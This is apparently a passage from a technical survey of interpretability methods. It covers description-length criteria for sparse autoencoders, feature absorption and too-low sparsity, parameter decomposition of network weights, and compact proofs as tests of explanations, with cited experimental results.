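Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, and kept those with a mean squared error of about 0.015. They rounded the strengths as far as they could without noticeably increasing the error, to about 5 bits each, and then calculated the description length from how often each rounded value occurred.

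Narrow dictionaries with many active features gave long descriptions because each description had to include many feature strengths. Their features were small fragments or blurry patterns. Very wide dictionaries with few active features also gave long descriptions, because identifying each feature took more bits. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the data. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description. Its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

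The autoencoders were compressing the images themselves, with no neural network to explain. Pen strokes are an appealing answer because people write digits with them, and the experiment suggests that short descriptions can have readable parts, but it can't show that those parts match a network's own steps. The reported lengths also leave out the dictionary. At 5 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 features would add about 65 bits per image if the sender spread those bits over the 60,000 training images. Including them could move the minimum toward a narrower dictionary.

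### Features that absorb other features

A stronger test uses artificial data whose correct features are known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built activations from four features with perpendicular directions, then trained an autoencoder with four dictionary entries on them. The first feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

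Chanin and colleagues then allowed the second feature to occur only when the first did, as "the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". The autoencoder now learned the wrong features. Its "short" feature combined the directions of both true features, and its "starts with S" feature was inactive whenever "short" was active. They call this *feature absorption*. It lowers L0 because one active feature represents both, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

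Description length does not necessarily prevent this error. The table compares three ways of coding the two related features, using the frequencies from the experiment.

| Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct features, each coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "Short" absorbs "starts with S" | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Correct features, with "short" coded only when "starts with S" is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |

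With a separate code for each feature, absorption shortens the description as well as lowering L0 whenever the general feature is active on less than half of the tokens. The correct features give a shorter description only if the code takes the hierarchy into account and uses no bits for "short" when the word starts with another letter.

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed hierarchical codes of this kind, with "animal" and "bird" as their example. They consider these codes compatible with independent additivity because a reader can still understand each family of features separately. However, they compared the hierarchical code with one that has mutually exclusive features. In the first row of the table, an ordinary dictionary containing the right features does worst. Replacing L0 with description length therefore avoids absorption only if the researcher also changes the code. Even then, the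 advantage here is under 0.02 bits per token.

The same thing happens in language models. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", and a second feature that was active on variants of "short". Removing the second feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if the experimenters first took out the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. The model was therefore using that direction for "short", even though the feature that seemed to represent it was off.

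Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the highest average rate at about 0.35. It also cautions that a dictionary with absorbed features can describe the model correctly even if it disagrees with the list of features that generated the data. That is fair for the activations, since the directions still add up to the right total. But anyone using the "starts with S" feature to detect words that start with S would miss some, and missing cases of deception in the same way would be much more serious.

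*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as feature splitting with a leftover category. The broad "starts with S" feature comes to represent only the tokens that start with S and have no feature of their own. This suggests building the hierarchy into the dictionary, as *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. On Gemma 2 2B, these autoencoders had significantly less absorption and splitting than the alternatives. This result fits the arithmetic in the table, although their training doesn't minimise description length.

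### Too few active features

An autoencoder can also learn wrong features if the researcher sets L0 too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, with random correlations between them. When they trained an autoencoder with L0 set to 11, it learned all 50 correctly. With L0 at 18, it learned many of them but mixed others together. With L0 at 5, every feature in the dictionary was a mixture.

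They also built an autoencoder by hand from the correct features and limited it to five active features at a time. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, which had the wrong features. A researcher comparing their errors at equal sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

An example with two features, where the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time, shows the cause. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the second on another 40%, always with strength 1. Using the first feature's true direction gives no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, or 0.4 on average. A direction halfway between the two gives an error of 0.5 when the first is alone and none when both are present, or 0.2 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low in such a setting,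 the correct features are not even a local optimum, so training moves away from them. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the correct features with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and the autoencoder still learned mixtures.

Increasing L0 later in training did not fully correct the features an autoencoder had learned. Autoencoders whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong features, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

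Description length penalizes an autoencoder for using too many active features but not for using too few. With a dictionary of 50 features and 7 bits for each strength, five active features take about 63 bits to describe, 11 take about 139 and 18 take about 228. The autoencoder with 18 is no more accurate than the correct one with 11, so its longer message is a disadvantage. The one with five has the shortest message and can be excluded only by the error limit, so it would be rejected under a limit of 2 but chosen under a limit of 3.

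Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it requires autoencoders with nearly equal errors. The definition only requires errors below the limit, but the researcher has to choose the limit, and that choice determines L0. In the artificial data, a very strict limit works because the correct dictionary leaves almost no error. Autoencoders for language models always leave some error, and nobody knows how much the right features would leave.

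Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The features were most useful for detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200. Below that value, the directions in the dictionary suddenly became more alike, as they had in the artificial data when L0 was too low. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The formula gives 4,400 bits per token for 200 active features and 1,100 for 50, so a preference for short messages would push researchers further in the wrong direction, toward a lower L0, unless they also demanded much greater accuracy.

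In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) generalise this result. They use the same sender-receiver setup but measure the message only by L0, leaving out the length of the dictionary. In a simplified model, they show that requiring every feature to represent a single concept can raise either L0 or the error. In one example with three concepts and a dictionary with room for only two features, replacing the feature for concept B with a blend of A and B reduces the error if B occurs with A more often than without it.

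Including the dictionary in the description length would help in that example. With enough data, a third direction adds almost nothing to the length per token, so the sender could use a separate feature for each concept. But blending two concepts into one feature can still shorten the message when they usually occur together, as in the correlated case of feature splitting. If the network handles those concepts separately, the shortest description will contain the wrong features.

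### Tests on larger models

Nobody appears to have chosen a language model's dictionary by its full description length and then checked it against features known in advance. Such a check would be hard because, according to *HiPACE* (2026), it is still unknown whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists, and autoencoders trained separately on the same activations find inconsistent features.

Mencattini and colleagues tried to get around this by testing whether existing interpretability measures follow the trade-off their theory predicts. Using published results for autoencoders trained on Gemma, they compared pairs in which one autoencoder did at least as well as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. The theory predicts that the better autoencoder should mix more concepts. A common automated score, in which a language model rates how well descriptions fit the features,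 contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs for one type of autoencoder.

They conclude that the score is unreliable. It may be, but their theorem is about the best dictionary achievable at each level of L0 and error, and trained autoencoders may be much worse. One autoencoder could then be sparser, more accurate and more readable than another simply because its training went better.

Other researchers have changed one term of the formula at a time. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made each feature either on or off, so the sender had no strengths to transmit. For the GPT-2 autoencoder described above, this would shorten the message from 1,405 bits to about 950. They trained such dictionaries on two small language models, mostly using *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input.

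The average on/off feature was easier to interpret, but the reconstructions were less accurate. The on/off dictionaries also contained more features that were active extremely often and hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent on/off feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature exceeded 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better. They suspect that the very frequent features had taken over the information that weak activations used to carry. The result suggests that shortening one part of the message can make another part harder to interpret, though it was not a test of minimum description length because the reconstruction errors differed.

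The most direct recent use of description length is *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which studies a vision model. It groups directions into blocks that switch on together, so that one feature can represent a position on a curve or surface instead of only a strength. Blocks save bits because each block is identified once, instead of each direction separately. With 25,000 directions and 7 bits per coefficient, describing two separate directions takes about 43 bits, while describing a block of two takes about 28.

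Reconstruction error alone favours ever larger blocks, so Fel and colleagues used description length to choose the size. On the vision model DINOv3, all three of their block designs gave shorter descriptions than ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the features typically had two to four dimensions. They also tested the designs on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. For each shape, the matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The designs that gave shorter descriptions on DINOv3 were also more accurate on data with known features, but Fel and colleagues had built that data to have the structure that blocks assume.

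## Decomposing a network's weights into the shortest description

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, but one can instead describe the weights used to compute them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, and searching for the split that gives the shortest description of the parts the network uses on each input.

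### Parts that add up to the network

A network's weights can be written as one long list of numbers. A *parameter component* is another list of the same length, and a decomposition is a set of components that sum to the original list. A component can have nonzero entries anywhere, so it can cover a mechanism that involves many neurons in several layers. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues expect one component to implement this fact. They expect that removing it would change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

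They train the components to have three properties, with a separate penalty for each:

- **Faithfulness** here means that the components sum to the network's weights. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the sum and the weights.
- **Minimality** means that the network needs as few components as possible on any one input. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and penalises any difference from the original output.
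- **Simplicity** means that each component contains as little machinery as possible, which they measure by its *rank*.

The rank of a weight matrix is roughly the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one matrix reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A component's rank is the sum of its matrices' ranks. Because rank changes in whole steps, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Braun and colleagues therefore penalise a smooth substitute, the sum of |λ|^p over each matrix's singular values λ, where p is 1 or less. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its directions.

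Minimality assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. The method would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if the network used all of them on every token, according to a comment by one of the researchers on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post about a later version of the method.

### The length in bits

The penalties come from a minimum description length argument. Suppose there are C rank-one components. The description lists only the active ones, as in the message for a sparse autoencoder, using log₂ C bits to name each and α bits to record how much it affects the output.

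If two rank-one pieces are always active together, listing them separately takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits. Treating them as one component of rank two takes log₂ C + 2α, because they share a name. The general formula for the length on an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α r_c),

where the sum covers the components active on x and r_c is the rank of component c.

The value of α determines how many mechanisms the network appears to have. If α is zero, the shortest description has a single component, the whole network. If α is very large, every component stays at rank one. In between, merging two equally common rank-one pieces shortens the description if they occur together often enough. With 1,024 components, each piece must occur in more than two thirds of the cases where the other does if α is 10, and in more than eight ninths if α is 40. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of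 the decomposition, which a researcher therefore has to choose.

The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the components themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues use it in their 2026 work on language models to group small pieces into larger ones. They justify its two terms by imagining two kinds of reader. A reader who wants explanations for a whole dataset receives the dictionary once and then needs only the names of the active components. A reader who wants to understand a single input must receive the active components' weights, which take more bits if their rank is higher. The formula adds the two description lengths, and α sets their relative importance.

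In training, Braun and colleagues replaced log₂ C and α with coefficients tuned by hand. For example, they set the simplicity coefficient to 0.7 for one version of a toy network and 20 for another. The method therefore minimises a weighted penalty inspired by description length, not an actual number of bits.

### Recovering known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs all five, which is possible because few inputs are nonzero at once, so their directions can overlap. Each input has its own column of weights, and these columns are the natural mechanisms. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could find at most two parts, but this method found all five columns.

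The recovered columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, where 1 means exactly the same direction. In a version with 40 inputs and 10 numbers, the similarity was 0.996. But the columns were too short, at about 89% and 94% of the correct length.

Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It had only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half the components barely changed the output as long as those for the active inputs remained. But some components also carried part of a second function, and removing them caused larger errors when that function was needed.

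The last toy network spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons. The method found components that spanned both layers, though more of them served two functions.

The researchers inferred the mechanisms of these trained networks instead of building them in. An appendix describes a network they built by hand, with a separate set of ten neurons for each of four wave-like functions. In an example picked from many runs, the components mostly matched the four functions, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in the settings gave very different results.

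Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, then found an error in the earlier analysis of the 100-function network. The original method split the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into about 100 parts, one per function. The newer method treats that matrix as a single mechanism of rank 50, used on every input. Bushnaq et al. think the newer result is more accurate and attribute the earlier one to a poorly chosen setting for the number of active components.

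That setting averaged 1.28 components per input. One function was active at a time on average, so this was too few for both its component and another that was always active. The tidy decomposition into 100 parts was therefore partly a result of how many parts the researchers had allowed per input.

The newer method doesn't need this setting. On the toy networks that compress their inputs, it recovered the columns with a similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 3% of the correct values. This is better evidence than the original results, which often required extensive tuning to reach the expected answer, something a researcher can't do without already knowing that answer.

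### A lookup table made of weights

A decomposition can satisfy all the conditions so far without explaining how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that works like a lookup table. It has an invented low-rank component for each input in the dataset, which produces the right output and is declared the only one needed for that input. A leftover component, which is not needed for any input, equals the original weights minus all the invented components, so that the full set sums to the original weights.

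A decomposition with one invented component per input reproduces every output, but someone could make it without looking inside the network, and it gives no answer for new inputs. It could still easily score better than a real decomposition on the formula for description length. Naming one of a billion invented components takes about 30 bits, while naming the 205 components that Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a language model typically uses takes about 2,700 bits.

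A small example shows the problem. Suppose a network computes 2a + 3b, so its weights are (2, 3). It outputs 5 for the input (1, 1) and 8 for (1, 2). We can invent a component P with weights (5, 0) for the first input and a component Q with weights (0, 4) for the second. This leaves a remainder R with weights (−3, −1). P implies that the network ignores b when the input is (1, 1), which is false. The table shows what happens on that input when different components are present.

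| Components present | Combined weights | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 0) | 5 |
| P, Q and R | (2, 3) | 5 |
| P and Q | (5, 4) | 9 |
| P and R | (2, −1) | 1 |

The decomposition passes if we remove Q and R together, keep both, or shrink both by half. It fails if we remove only one of them, although neither is supposed to matter on this input.

To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unneeded components can be removed, wholly or partly, *in any combination* without changing the output. Splitting the network into (2, 0) and (0, 3) meets this requirement. On the input (1, 0), for example, shrinking the second component by any amount leaves the output unchanged. On (1, 1) both components are needed, so this split gives the longer description of that input.

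The same requirement applies to the earlier example of a circuit in which one part adds 1 and another subtracts it. Removing only one of them changes the answer, so both count as needed. A description that omits both would be shorter, but it would not meet the requirement.

The requirement does not force a description to include backups. In the "A or B" network described earlier, a description that says only A is needed would pass, because the output is correct whether B is present, absent or weakened. The shortest acceptable description therefore still leaves out one of the two nodes that produce the output.

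### Random and adversarial ablation

Components can be removed by any amount, so testing every combination is impossible. Braun and colleagues had already stated the requirement, but they only estimated each component's effect from gradients. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced these estimates with random ablation. They trained small networks to predict each component's *causal importance* for each input, a number *g* from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A component with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Another penalty pushes the importances toward zero.

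They also replaced components as large as the whole network with *subcomponents*, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Subcomponents take far less memory, but researchers have to group them afterwards to recover mechanisms that span several matrices.

Random ablation can miss rare combinations of subcomponents whose ablation does a lot of damage. For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues added *adversarial* ablation, which uses an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents. They decomposed 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, leaving out those that store representations of individual tokens.

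The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in a text. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents present, 2.84 under random ablation, and 3.02 with only the subcomponents that had an importance above 0.5.

These increases are larger than they look. When the researchers kept every subcomponent with an importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model reached about 12% of the way through training. The short description therefore loses much of what the model learned later.

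The adversarial results were worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured them by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing the wrong set of subcomponents judged unneeded can therefore change the model's output completely.

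Some failures of this kind are acceptable. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output at random. Their total is usually only about 0.3, but removing all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Few people would conclude that the network was using all 1,000 circuits. The researchers made such noise harder to exploit by requiring the search to use the same combination for a whole batch of texts. The reported figures include this restriction, so noise in a single text is unlikely to explain them.

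Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, but they have no satisfactory rule for how much to require. They suggest considering which ablations people would want to make in practice. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents that a model uses for biology, the model should still behave normally on other subjects.

The choice of test greatly affected the size of one circuit. The model correctly closes an angle bracket after the text "< u , v". Pruning with only the importance values left 14 subcomponents that made this prediction, but the resulting circuit failed completely under adversarial ablation. For the model's weaker prediction of the same bracket right after "u", pruning with adversarial ablation left 162 subcomponents.

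The smaller circuit is best understood as a partial explanation that includes some important parts. Removing two of its subcomponents from the full model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

The decomposition shortens the description of the model's computation on a single input, but it may not shorten the description of the whole model. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices they describe. The 205 subcomponents needed at one position take fewer than a million.

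The researchers also edited the model by changing the output direction of one subcomponent, which is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, which supports their account of what the subcomponent does. But they had chosen a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

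### The penalty on frequent use

A subcomponent can have rank one and still do two unrelated jobs. In the network that computes 2a + 3b, suppose that a and b are never both nonzero. The weights (2, 3) form a single rank-one matrix, which the network needs on every input. Splitting it into (2, 0) and (0, 3) still leaves one active piece per input, so minimality doesn't favor the split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions.

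They therefore added a penalty of roughly

s log₂(1 + s)

for each subcomponent, where s is the number of times the model needs it. If a and b are each nonzero on 500 of 1,000 inputs, the combined piece has a penalty of about 9,967. The two separate pieces have a total of about 8,969, so the penalty favours splitting them.

The theoretical argument for this penalty is that the weights of more frequently used subcomponents must be written down more precisely. Rounding a subcomponent's weights can damage the output each time the model uses that subcomponent, so the total damage is roughly proportional to s. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the rounding errors must shrink as s grows, and the number of bits per weight must grow in proportion to log₂ s. For example, if the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per weight.

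This explains the logarithm, but multiplying it by s counts the bits for the extra precision every time the model uses the subcomponent. That makes sense if a reader receives each input's explanation separately. If the reader already has the dictionary, those bits would count only once, and two pieces could take more bits than one. The argument also assumes that every subcomponent is equally sensitive to rounding. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error.

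### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, the relatives of sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, and with *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. These methods use different kinds of parts, so the researchers measured sparsity in three ways:

- the number of active features in a layer or active subcomponents in a weight matrix
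- the number used to reconstruct one MLP block's output, which accounts for cross-layer features and for the two matrices in each block
- the total number of parameters in the active parts

By all three measures, the new method raised the model's loss less than transcoders with the same sparsity. But it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately. When all the methods were trained on the final output, this advantage disappeared. One set of transcoders then raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the new method.

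That result came from a test in which each transcoder received the original model's activations. When errors from earlier transcoders could affect later ones, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The weight decomposition raised it by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. This stability is better evidence than the first sparsity comparison that the decomposition describes the model's own computation, because a transcoder can do well in one setting by learning to compensate for that setting's errors.

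The number of parts in use was also more stable. Transcoders given a larger dictionary used almost all of the new features. The weight decomposition regularly used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, whether the researchers allowed half or four times as many as in the main experiment. They attribute this to the requirement that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, which prevents the method from splitting one mechanism into many specialised pieces.

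The method finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read from or write to, and 0.28 for the rank-one matrices as a whole. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01 on the last measure, so the runs had something in common. Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, were much more consistent, at 0.81.

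A network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to its weights, rather than a single correct set of mechanisms. If so, minimising description length can rule out some decompositions but cannot identify a single correct one.

### Which description to shorten

Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would mainly describe the network's weights, while the aim is to explain its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of what the network does with them. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

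Because the network contains nonlinear functions, the combined effect of its subcomponents can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one subcomponent sends 1 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −1. Separately, they produce outputs of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but together they produce 0. With 205 active subcomponents there are 20,910 pairs, and a full explanation might have to describe many of their interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the interactions are simpler than they could be, but they consider it far from conclusive.

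Rank is also an imperfect measure of a single component's complexity because, as Braun and colleagues point out, it depends on how the network is divided into layers. The same computation can have a higher rank when spread over several layers than when done in one, so a preference for low rank can favour one mechanism over another for reasons unrelated to the computation's complexity.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that no principled, general measure of a component's simplicity exists yet, and they have no reason to think that rank and frequency of use are the best substitutes. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient could replace rank, since it need not depend on the division into layers. But that coefficient has limitations too, since it was the same with one neuron as with two in the earlier example of duplicated XOR neurons.

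## Length of proof as a test of an explanation

Researchers can judge an explanation by how much work it saves in proving something about the network, instead of by counting its parts or bits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression researchers have achieved.

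### From an explanation to a guarantee

Anyone can prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof is exact but takes a lot of computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. A good explanation should let us prove a lower bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than brute force.

A program called a *verifier* takes the network's weights and the explanation and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any explanation, so a false one can at worst make the bound too low to be useful.

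The verifier assumes the most harmful possible values for any part of the network that the explanation leaves undescribed, so a proof has to show that even those values can't make the answer wrong. This is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which replaces the omitted parts with zeros or averages.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies the number that gets the most attention to the output.

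The *cubic* proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 40, 12. The verifier considers sequences that end in 12, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 17. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. The verifier therefore needs to check combinations of only three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000.

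The *sub-cubic* proofs do not go through even these. Because much smaller numbers get little attention, the verifier can assume the most harmful one instead of checking each. The table gives the computation required and the average guarantee for four of the 102 proof strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters that someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the structure the proof assumes.

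| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But it uses little of the mechanism, since its averaging argument applies to any network with this architecture. The sub-cubic proofs use the whole account of the mechanism and take about 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but they guarantee much lower accuracy. No proof in the table is best on both computation and accuracy, so a researcher still has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

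The guarantee also depends on how well the proof is written. Suppose two terms depend on the same number, so that whenever one is 1 the other is 5. Their sum is always 6, but a verifier that takes the worst case of each term separately can guarantee only 2. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the shared variation into one term. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The step uses some knowledge of which terms vary, but it is mostly better bookkeeping. A poor guarantee can therefore result from a crude proof rather than a wrong explanation.

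There is still some evidence that the score reflects faithfulness. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. They gave tighter guarantees for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption, even though the proofs were equally long. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how closely a network met the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

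### Errors without structure

It is hard to write a short proof that accounts for the small irregularities an explanation leaves out. The single-pattern approximation of attention has a small error, but Gross and colleagues also tried separately approximating each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention scores. When they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors don't combine that badly in practice, but nobody has a short explanation of why not.

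*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that supported this work, argues that the problem will make proofs about large networks infeasible. A proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the natural guess if the digits have no pattern.

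The post proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume that there is no further structure until someone points some out. This assumption works like Sober's razor of denial, except that researchers expect to revise it. Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy. However, it guarantees nothing. If an unnoticed part of a network cancels a circuit's output, a heuristic explanation will be wrong until someone finds that part.

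### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have compared rival explanations of another kind of small network by turning them into proofs. These networks learn to combine two shuffles of five objects by naming the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the two in order, an operation mathematicians call group multiplication. There are 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 ordered pairs to combine.

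Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use representation theory. This theory assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them and picks the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup but concluded that the neurons check where individual objects end up. Suppose the first shuffle moves the object in position 5 to position *p*, and the second moves the object in position *q* to position 1. One neuron adds two numbers. The first rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2 as *p* goes from 1 to 5, and the second falls from 4 to −4 in the same steps as *q* does. They sum to zero exactly when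 *p* equals *q*, which is when the combined shuffle moves the object from position 5 to position 1. Any other total rules that move out. The neuron passes on only positive totals, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to respond to the negative ones. Checks like this for all 25 pairs of positions are enough to identify the shuffle. The account is named after *cosets*, which here are sets of shuffles that all make a particular move.

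Stander and colleagues ran interventions whose results fitted their coset account. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Those networks can't be using cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the group has no suitable subgroups. Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as in the original experiments. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0% in both studies, while reversing both signs did almost no harm. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results that fitted it were weak evidence for it.

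Wu and colleagues then found structure that neither account had described. The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, which they call a *ρ-set*, much as the shuffles rearrange objects, and each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set. A neuron's response to an input has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions. Each account had therefore described a real property of the same neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

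To turn the ρ-set account into a proof, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. This network is symmetrical enough to get every input right by the same margin, which the verifier can find by running it once. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs for which this distance is smaller than the margin.

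The ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. Checking a network took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Wu and colleagues report no useful bound from either earlier account. The verifier for the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and the paper doesn't describe a verifier for the representation account alone, which treated the network's nonlinear steps as a black box.

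For about half the networks, the ρ-set account guaranteed nothing either. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs were useful because they led the researchers to networks they had wrongly thought they understood.

But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for the rival coset account themselves, and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Their own account also failed to give meaningful bounds when they tried to bound the networks' loss instead of accuracy.

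The threefold saving in time doesn't include the work of finding the explanation. One step of the automated search was so unreliable that Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept whichever result gave the best guarantee. For a network this small, the search could easily take longer than the 1.45 seconds that the explanation saves. The saving should matter more for larger groups, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of elements for brute force but only with the square for the ρ-set proof.

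Anyone who chose the shorter of the two original accounts would have chosen an incomplete one. The account that gave the best proofs is more detailed than either, so a longer explanation can lead to a shorter proof.

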